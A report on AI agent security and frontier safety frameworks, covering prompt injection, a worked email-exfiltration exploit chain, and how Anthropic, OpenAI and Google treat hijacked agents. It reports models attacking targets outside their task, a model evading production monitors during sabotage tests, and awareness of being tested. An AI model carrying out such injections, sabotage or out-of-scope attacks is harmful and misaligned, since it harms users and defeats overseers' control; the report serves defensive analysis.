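# Agent Security Flaws and Deployment Risk Thresholds at AI Developers

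## Agent compromise, exploit chains and deployment thresholds

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as browsing the web, running code or sending email. The model itself only produces text. Software around it, called the scaffolding or harness, turns some of that text into actions, passes the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. There is no settled definition of an agent, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, gives a broad one in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It requires at least one generative model, plus scaffolding that lets it take "a range of discretionary actions".

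Agents are useful because they can access things like mailboxes, cloud drives, a company's source code and logged-in browsers. They also read material written by strangers, and an outsider who controls some of that material can sometimes steer what the agent does next. Agent compromise is the general term for an outsider gaining influence over what a deployed agent does, against the wishes of its user or operator.

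Developers of the most capable models publish policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, on when a model is too dangerous to release. These policies grew out of concern about what a model could help its own users do. An attacker could also cause harm through somebody else's agent, and how well the frameworks cover that risk depends partly on how such attacks work.

### Why agents confuse data with instructions

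Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces the underlying problem to the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. AT&T stopped this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Websites later had a similar problem with SQL injection, where text that a visitor types into a form reaches the database as a command. Programmers can prevent this by defining the command in advance and sending the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains.

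Language models have no such cure yet. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened, and nothing in the mechanism marks which parts are instructions and which are only text to read. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, or label outside text as data. Both measures make attacks harder, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions hidden in outside text.

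Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this by placing instructions in the material a model reads. It is direct when the attacker puts the instructions in the user's side of the conversation, usually by typing them, and indirect when the agent picks them up from a web page, email, file or tool result. In David C's example, a job applicant could hide instructions in a CV for a recruiter's screening system to obey. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, sort attackers by the access they need. Indirect attackers need the least, because they can attack without an account or any contact with the agent, as long as they can write something it will later read. The paper describes them as the most constrained kind of attacker but also highly realistic.

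David C goes further, suggesting that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old security term for a privileged program that an unprivileged party tricks into acting for it. He hedges this argument, which rests on how present models work and leaves open what engineers can do with the system around the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, describes CaMeL, a design that translates the user's request into restricted program code and tracks where each piece of data came from. A separate program then enforces the rules, so text from a web page cannot silently become a command even if the model mistakes it for one. This makes the agent less flexible, and the Forum expects developers to keep combining such strict controls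 with detectors that catch only some attacks.

### From a planted message to a data leak

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can feed it input or reach its functions. A plain chatbot has a small one, since nearly everything comes in through the text box. An agent adds web pages, incoming mail, shared files, the output of each tool, and often a memory that persists between sessions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the surface grows with the product of these additions rather than their sum. This is a loose description rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound enough, because an instruction arriving through any channel may set off any tool.

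Attackers can build an exploit chain, a sequence of weaknesses in which each gives the attacker what is needed to exploit the next. The chain ends in a harm that no single weakness would cause alone. Suppose an employee uses an assistant that can search the company mailbox and send mail. An outsider sends the employee an email containing text meant for the assistant. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because anyone may email the employee. Later, the employee asks for a summary of that morning's email. The assistant reads the planted message, and the model treats the text in it as part of its task.

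If the model had no tools, the only harm would be a bad summary. But this assistant can search the mailbox, and it looks for confidential messages. The mail server allows this because the assistant is using the employee's own access. The assistant then sends what it found to an address outside the company. The employee gets a summary of the morning's email and may notice nothing, because users tend to see only an agent's final response (Ahmad, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026).

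The chain is hard to catch because searching and sending are what the company wanted the assistant to do. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) states more generally that the risk comes from combining tools, and that no single use need be unsafe. A reviewer who checked each permission separately could therefore approve them all. Memory makes the problem worse, because an agent that saves the planted text as a note to itself may act on it weeks after any filter inspected the original email.

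An attacker's gains depend at least as much on the agent's permissions as on the first flaw. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection does limited damage to an agent in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with few tools, but the same injection could lead to stolen data or unauthorised system changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. David C suggests estimating the damage by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Kim and colleagues distinguish design choices that mainly widen the attack surface (untrusted inputs, memory and third-party tools) from those that mainly determine how bad a successful attack will be (access to sensitive data and the ability to make changes).

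A popular rule of thumb that follows from the mailbox example is to avoid what the writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of these breaks the chain. The company could let the assistant read mail only from known senders, show it only part of the mailbox, or restrict outgoing mail to approved recipients, but each restriction makes the assistant less useful. The rule also addresses only data theft. An agent that can delete files or make payments could do serious damage without leaking private data.

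### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how much harm a successful attack would do. Likelihood is the probability that someone tries the attack and succeeds. Risk combines the two for a given system in a given setting. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) define risk in nearly these terms and add that it depends on the controls in place. The same model can therefore carry a small risk in one product and a large one in another.

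An experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) shows why severity and likelihood need separate treatment. CAISI staff tried to make an agent running on a 2024 model carry out five unwanted tasks. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, averaged 57%. That average gives equal weight to sending a harmless email to a stranger and to downloading and running a malicious program. Attempts to steal a large amount of data succeeded less often, though such a theft would hurt the user far more than a stray email. Running the malicious program had both a high success rate and serious consequences.

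The likelihood that an agent will be compromised depends on how many times an attacker can try, as well as on the attack success rate. When CAISI staff repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The likelihood also depends on whether attackers choose to target agents at all, which a laboratory test of a fixed set of attacks cannot measure. In its reply to CAISI's request for information, Anthropic (2026) judged that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, and expected this to change as companies gave agents access to more valuable things.

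### Four dangers that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI security run together several problems that have different victims and different remedies.

In misuse, the adversary is the user, who asks a capable model for help with something harmful, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network. Developers respond by training models to refuse, filtering requests and closing accounts. CAISI left the misuse of agents for cyberattacks out of its 2026 request.

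In agent compromise, the user is the victim. The attacker uses permissions that the user granted for good reasons, and the model doesn't need any dangerous knowledge for the attack to work. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not detect an attacker's instruction to forward an invoice.

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. In Anthropic's example, an agent with no access to the personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it has permission to read. Anthropic argues that the US government's existing security guidance has no category for such failures, because it assumes either an outside attacker or a human who deliberately misuses the system. This slightly overstates the gap, because CAISI's request itself lists uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens the confidentiality, integrity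 or availability of data. But the salary case breaches confidentiality only in a loose sense, so part of the gap remains.

Theft of model weights is a separate risk from agent compromise. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model beyond the developer's control and undo its training to refuse. The victim is usually the developer, and the theft need not involve any user's agent. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, describes the "security measures" in developers' frameworks as safeguards against unauthorised access to model weights and other sensitive assets. A long chapter on security in such a framework may therefore not concern attacks on agents.

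These dangers can occur together. For instance, an outsider might take over an agent that works inside an AI company and use it to try to steal the company's model weights. The distinction still matters because a safeguard against one danger may do nothing about the others.

### If-then commitments and why agent compromise fits them badly

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced one. Most of these frameworks share a core idea that Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains most clearly: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further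 development until they are. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

In Carnegie's worked example, tests show that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. These conditions, which address misuse and weight theft, amount to a deployment threshold, meaning a condition that must hold before a model or product may be released or stay in use.

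This arrangement lets people who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come sign the same commitment, and it requires little while models stay below the threshold. It also gives test designers a definite question to answer, though the answer has been less clear in practice. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and that some models had come close to a threshold without clearly passing it.

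Agent compromise raises a problem that better capability tests would not solve, because the "if" in these commitments describes the model, while exposure to attack depends largely on the deployment. A company might put a model behind a chat window, connect it to customers' mailboxes a month later, and then let it browse the web and make payments. The weights never change, so a test of what the model knows about pathogens would give the same result throughout, even as an outsider gains first a way to attack the agent and then something worth stealing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes permission scope as the place "where abstract capability turns into blast radius" and argues that the way a company configures an agent can account for much of its risk. It bases this argument on an illustrative case and does not estimate how much of the risk configuration explains.

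A model's exposure to attack also does not simply rise with its capability. The model in CAISI's experiment resisted known attacks better than its predecessor but failed against new ones that the testers designed for it. A more capable model might be harder to fool but also more useful to an attacker who succeeds. Users and other companies, rather than the developer, often choose the permissions, frequently after release. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the potential damage grows with the trust and permissions a user has granted. A developer that makes a single deployment decision at release therefore has to make it without most of this information.

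An if-then rule might still cover agents. A developer could base the "if" on an agent's access instead of its ability, which is roughly how the proposal to forbid any agent from combining all three parts of the lethal trifecta works. A defender of the present frameworks might reply that they exist for catastrophes, and that a leaked mailbox is a matter for ordinary product security. That is fair for mailboxes, but the reply is weaker if a chain that starts with a planted email can end in something much worse. CAISI mentions in its request that flaws in agents might in future harm critical infrastructure and public safety. The strength of the reply therefore depends largely on how much harm such a chain can cause, which a capability threshold does not measure.

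## Attacks on deployed agents in the Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's frontier safety framework has a separate category for the hijacking of a customer's agent. Both frameworks have clauses that could cover it, but how far they do depends on their exact wording. OpenAI also runs at least one safeguard that should work against a hijacked agent, regardless of how its framework classifies the problem.

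### Anthropic's thresholds and how it decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms AI could cause, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026.

The policy centres on a table of four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and the other covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. The third threshold covers AI systems that could do lasting damage through sabotage in important settings, and the fourth covers models that can automate research, especially AI research.

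Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic does measure its models' hacking ability, and it reports in a later system card that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. The missing threshold matters for agent compromise because an attacker who takes over someone's agent could use its hacking ability.

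Under Anthropic's framework, crossing a threshold no longer automatically triggers a fixed list of safeguards. In earlier versions of the framework, Anthropic committed to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

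Anthropic's deployment decisions now rest on judgement. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risk that remains after safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with powers over the board, must also approve.

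Anthropic also commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such a model have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Elsewhere it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. A serious flaw in an agent product would not by itself trigger a delay under any of these clauses.

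### Where a hijacked agent might fit

Anthropic's closest threshold to agent compromise is the one for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Thresholds usually describe only what a model can do, but this one also depends partly on how people deploy the model, because the definition includes access. Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold".

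Under Anthropic's definition, the sabotage must be something the system could carry out "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", but Anthropic doesn't specify who does the directing. Suppose an agent helps run safety tests at an AI company, and text that an outsider planted in a public code repository leads it to falsify the results. On a literal reading, the outsider has deliberately directed the system towards sabotage, and the case could meet every part of the definition.

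The threshold is harder to apply to a customer's agent. If such an agent leaks a firm's mailbox, the leak does not make a global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic also expects the threshold to apply at first mainly to systems used inside major AI companies, and later perhaps to systems in government and other high-stakes settings.

The recommended safeguards also suggest that Anthropic was concerned with a different danger. Some of them, such as restricting what models can reach and monitoring what they do, would limit a hijacked agent too. But Anthropic also counts evidence that a model is not inclined to deceive or sabotage people, which is much less useful against hijacking because even a well-meaning agent can obey a planted instruction.

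The weapons thresholds are less applicable to attacks on deployed agents. For the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show that people will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through "their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". An outsider who writes a malicious web page is not using Anthropic's product in the ordinary sense and has not stolen any weights. For better-funded attackers, Anthropic adds "unauthorized access to or modification of models". Its examples are stolen and altered weights, though the wording alone comes closer to describing an attack on a deployed agent.

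Anthropic could address agent compromise in a Risk Report without rewriting its policy, because the four thresholds set only the minimum list of threat models a report must cover. Between regular reports, it must publish a new analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds inside the company. Giving an existing model more access, such as connecting it to millions of mailboxes, would not require a new analysis, though the next regular report would still cover the model.

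### The Risk Reports and their critics

Anthropic starts from the model's own goals when it applies the sabotage threshold. Sabotage is the first threat model in its February *Risk Report* (2026), and the analysis includes a finding of "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". In a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a model that uses its access within an organisation to "autonomously exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" systems or decisions. The word "autonomously" is at best an awkward match for an agent that an outsider is steering.

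Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers February to July. According to a blog post for security readers, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report has four threat models, and the ratings for two of them got worse, though neither rose above "low". The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic has linked its greater uncertainty to recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. None of the four threat models is specifically about outsiders who take over a customer's agent.

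Anthropic also wrote that it was less sure of its assessment of an unreleased internal model than of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If capability is getting harder to measure, a framework that depends on capability thresholds becomes harder to apply, even to the dangers it was designed for.

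Outside criticism has mostly concerned the weapons thresholds and the lack of independent checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* criticizes Anthropic for changing its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that its models may give such groups significant help, but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. It wrote in the policy's changelog that it changed the wording to better track the threat it is worried about. The Next Web also points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of the reports and had not used it.

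*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out a gap in Anthropic's weapons filters that the company didn't notice for eleven months. The commentator thezvi took a kinder view in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He found some of the disclosures alarming but credited Anthropic for publishing them voluntarily, and he was moderately reassured, provided that the company was not leaving out the worst.

These disputes are only indirectly relevant to agents. A threshold for agent compromise would be no firmer than the process for changing it, and a filter failing unnoticed for eleven months suggests that any safeguard could do the same if nobody tests it continuously.

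Anthropic's general answer to complaints about the policy's scope, given in the policy itself, is that it wants the document to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It handles other concerns through its usage policy, its research and separate documents for legal requirements. That division is reasonable, but it means a customer can't learn from the policy how much exposure to hijacking would lead Anthropic to withhold a product.

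### OpenAI's bar for severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 15, 2025) aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

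For cybersecurity, the two levels work as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Strong security controls, safeguards against misuse for external release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
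| Critical | Find unknown flaws and build working exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, but the framework contains no formula for what counts as sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

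To choose safeguards, OpenAI must first identify the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment. It then considers separate safeguards for "two of the main ways", a malicious user and a misaligned model that causes the harm autonomously. This wording allows for other ways, and if OpenAI thought that hijacked agents could plausibly cause severe harm, its procedure would require it to include hijacking among them.

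### Could an attack on an agent reach that bar?

Most such attacks would fall far short. If each compromised agent cost its user $10,000, an attacker would have to compromise 20 million agents to do $200 billion of damage. Agents built on the same model may share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one could work on many. But the developer would have a good chance of noticing and stopping it long before the damage reached that level.

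This kind of slow accumulation is even less likely to qualify under OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger. The harm must be either immediate once it happens or impossible to remedy. It must also be something people could not have caused in the same way, at the same scale or cost, without advanced AI, and criminals were stealing mail and money long before agents existed.

A single agent could do far more damage if it had access to a system such as a power grid or a payment network. But another of OpenAI's criteria requires that capability tests can closely track the potential for harm, and no such test can measure the permissions an operator grants later. Agent compromise could therefore be dangerous enough to track without meeting OpenAI's criteria for tracking it.

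Version 2 set a precedent for leaving such a problem out when it dropped persuasion, the use of models to manipulate people's views, because persuasion did not fit the criteria. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, usage policies and misuse investigations. Product security could similarly cover prompt injection.

A hijacking would most plausibly reach the bar if the attacker used the agent's own abilities. Hijacking an ordinary assistant gives an attacker little beyond the user's files. But if an agent's underlying model can break into well-defended systems, an attacker who hijacks the agent may gain some of that ability without having an account that OpenAI could refuse or close. This possibility became more than theoretical when OpenAI released a model at the Critical level.

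### The decision to release Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

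Some of the evidence came from OpenAI's own experts, who had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system without guidance on how to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its normal defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control within 12 hours.

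External tests by the security company Irregular gave slightly less striking results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both Critical conditions refer to hardened targets, so the designation depended on how OpenAI interpreted its own experiments.

The framework calls for development to halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI held back part of the work. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, restarting a major one on August 28, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this satisfied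 the halt requirement depends on when OpenAI specified its new safeguards.

OpenAI then judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and added a system that monitors the model for unauthorised actions and can stop them.

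### Whether the Astra safeguards cover hijacking

OpenAI planned its cyber safeguards around two pathways to severe harm. In one, malicious people use Astra to attack well-defended systems. In the other, the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody authorised. Hijacking has features of both, because a malicious person other than the user makes the agent act against the user's wishes. OpenAI does not name hijacking in its system card's cybersecurity threat model.

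Its part on malicious use does cover some closely related threats, including compromised accounts of trusted customers and users who combine individually permissible steps into a harmful whole. The second resembles an exploit chain, but the user creates it. In a hijacking, the account is genuine and its owner may be working normally while the agent follows someone else's instructions.

The part on unauthorised actions comes closer, since it covers harmful hacking that the model "initiates" without a request from an authorised user, even if nobody malicious is using the model. If a planted email led an agent to break into another company's server, most of that description would apply. It is debatable whether the agent would have "initiated" an attack that an outsider told it to make, but it would be strange for OpenAI to exclude the case on that ground, because the harm and the lack of permission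 would be the same.

OpenAI considers three catastrophes in this threat model: a self-spreading attack through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems. An outsider could in principle pursue any of them through somebody else's agent. The financial scenario involves "multibillion-dollar consequences", which may be well below the framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, so OpenAI seems willing to plan for somewhat smaller disasters than its formal definition requires.

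The system card covers prompt injection in a different part, under robustness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same separation. Its first point covers the Critical cyber threshold and mentions protections against misuse and misalignment, while resistance to prompt injection comes up only in the sixth, alongside the model's behaviour in browsers and workplaces.

In tests by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that a prompt injection would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios included data theft, system compromise and unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports the improvement without giving a level that Astra had to reach, and its framework attaches no consequence to either figure. By contrast, OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before it could release Astra because the model was found to have reached Critical cyber capability.

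The two subjects overlap despite their separate headings. OpenAI teaches Astra to recognise prompt injection as part of its alignment training. In one of its alignment tests, an agent doing a browsing task comes across a message board with instructions to behave improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The test closely resembles an indirect prompt injection, but OpenAI presents it as a test of unintended communication between agents.

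### Safeguards that would still work, and some that would not

For a user, whether the safeguards would stop a hijacked agent matters more than the heading OpenAI lists them under. Training a model to refuse dangerous cyber requests should help no matter who wrote them. If an attacker planted instructions in a web page to build an exploit, Astra might reject them because they came from the page or because of their content.

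Measures that focus on the account holder are less useful. Under OpenAI's framework, one argument that a release is safe is that the people who get access to the model can be trusted not to misuse it. But trusting these users does little to rule out misuse by outsiders who can influence their agents. Closing a user's account would stop that user's agent, but the attacker could move on to another.

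Daybreak Blue is OpenAI's programme for giving security specialists fuller access. An outsider who hijacked one of these specialists' agents would probably face weaker refusals than someone with an ordinary account. In one test that asked for working demonstrations of exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The higher figure is intentional, because defenders need to know which flaws are really exploitable. OpenAI still limits what these customers can do, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

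The misalignment monitor is the most promising safeguard against hijacking. It reads the agent's reasoning, actions and conversation for signs that the agent is going beyond what its user wanted, for instance by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes without permission. The monitor does not need to identify the cause, so an agent that starts sending out private files should look suspicious whether it was hijacked by a sentence in an email or the model's values are flawed.

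The monitor runs alongside the agent rather than approving each action in advance, so a quick theft might be over before the monitor pauses the task. The monitor also relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

One of OpenAI's monitoring experiments happens to resemble a hijacking. OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary coding task and secret instructions to sabotage company systems, such as by disabling monitoring, and checked whether separate monitors noticed. A monitor that had access to everything Astra did and was tuned to catch as much as possible missed almost none of the successful sabotage. OpenAI's production system did worse, and Astra sometimes kept an incident from receiving the top priority that alerts the security team.

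The resemblance is only partial, because the researchers removed the secret instructions from the record before the monitors saw it. In a real attack, the record would usually include the planted text, as part of the email or web page that the agent had read. That text could make the attack easier to detect, but it could also let the attacker mislead a monitor that is a language model.

### Doubts about the evidence on unauthorised actions

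If hijacking belongs under unauthorised actions, the quality of OpenAI's evidence on unauthorised actions also matters, and outside testers had reservations about that evidence. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after internet targets outside its task. Some of its actions were elaborate, such as using false identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the institute made it clearer that the internet was off limits, the number fell to 2 in 500 runs.

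It is hard to know what these results imply about real deployments, because Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes spotted errors that revealed it was. The results would be less worrying if Astra attacked only after correctly identifying a simulation, where nobody could be hurt. However, the institute noted that other developers' models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones in earlier incidents.

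Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little misbehaviour in Astra. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra referred to being tested in about half of the samples, and Apollo had only three days for its tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI accepts much of this. In a test OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked planted targets outside its task in more than half the runs, while Astra attacked none. A week after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of the limits of such tests, cautioning that a model that shows no failures in them may not respect every boundary in the real world. It also describes monitoring as extra protection that cannot replace alignment. None of this evidence directly measures how well Astra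 resists an attacker, because the institute and Apollo studied what it did without one.

### Changes in access and the planned revision

OpenAI's framework addresses changes after release more explicitly than Anthropic's policy does. It covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including major new features, if they mean that an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. In principle, giving a model access to mailboxes or payments could require a new review even if its weights stayed the same.

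The clause applies only if the new deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the existing safeguards report does not address, which makes it weaker against attacks on deployed agents. For a model below the High level, access to a million mailboxes would not count unless it also brought the model closer to a threshold. Astra is already at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so whether the clause applies depends on whether the existing safeguards report still covers the dangers of the new product. The wording of the clause will matter most for products like dots, always-on personal agents that run on Astra. OpenAI added an appendix about them to Astra's system card on September 29, less than four weeks after releasing the model.

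In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. When it placed Astra at that level in September 2026, it used version 2's two conditions for Critical cyber capability almost word for word. In August it had promised a revision to reflect the environments in which its models operate. Such a revision could make permissions and exposure to untrusted material part of the release decision. To do that, it would need to specify when a change of environment requires new safeguards, even if the model's capability test scores all stay the same.

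## Attacks on deployed agents in other developers' frameworks and in law

Google and Meta consider a model's tools when they decide how dangerous it is, mainly because tools make it more capable. Neither has published a level of exposure to outside attack that would stop it from releasing an agent. Two legal texts, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, now shape several developers' frameworks. SB 53 counts much smaller disasters as catastrophic than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, so an attack on an agent could more easily qualify. But both texts base developers' thresholds mainly on what a model can do.

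### Google's capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Version 3.1, published on April 17, introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google doesn't give a number of deaths or dollars for either "significant" or "severe."

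The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for AI research and misalignment. If a model reaches none of them, Google considers its risk acceptable, because it should be unable to contribute much to serious harm. Google would therefore accept the risk of a model of modest ability even if it connected the model to millions of people's mail and documents.

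Google gives circumstances more weight once a model reaches a level. It then releases the model only after an internal governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable. The body can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will deploy the model, how frequent and severe related incidents have been, and whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker protections. For a Critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough. Its listed safeguards against misuse include refusal training, account moderation and user verification, the last two of which rest on the assumption that the dangerous person is the account holder.

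Google DeepMind's definition of misuse is broader than that list suggests. It covers threat actors who use the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" to cause harm, whether or not they are customers. It would include an outsider who hijacked somebody's coding agent and made it break into a power company, provided the underlying model had reached the cyber level. The theft of a mailbox would not count, because searching and forwarding mail are not critical capabilities.

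Google's framework may also apply to attacks on the company's own research agents. For models that reach its levels for AI research and misalignment, Google reviews risky internal uses too, such as building its security infrastructure. Reviewers may consider whether outside attackers could get around the safeguards, so an attempt to manipulate a research agent with planted text would be relevant. One suggested safeguard, limiting what the model can access or do, would help whether the model was misaligned or hijacked.

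Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "security mitigations" to mean measures that prevent people from stealing or altering model weights. The standard it recommends for models that reach the misuse levels may include processing untrusted inputs in a sandbox, but it lists this as a protection for the weights, not as a defence for agents. The framework also mentions Google's Secure AI Framework, which extends to applications, and says that other security considerations may lead to stricter measures than it requires. It doesn't mention prompt injection or make an agent's resistance to it a condition of release.

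Google tests models with tools, scaffolding and other aids to estimate what systems built on them could do, which makes it less likely to underestimate a model's abilities. After the first release, a later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google also thinks the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the risk. Giving the same model access to more mailboxes would probably not require one. Monitoring after release could still lead Google to revise its assessment, especially after an incident.

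Much therefore depends on how Google interprets its own rules. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security standard but calls the governance section thin. It also criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. An outsider would struggle to find out whether Google had considered hijacking in a particular release decision.

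### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from disasters the company wants to prevent. Version 2, from April 7, 2026, covers cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. For each disaster, Meta describes threat scenarios that could produce it, identifies the abilities an AI model would need, and tests for those abilities.

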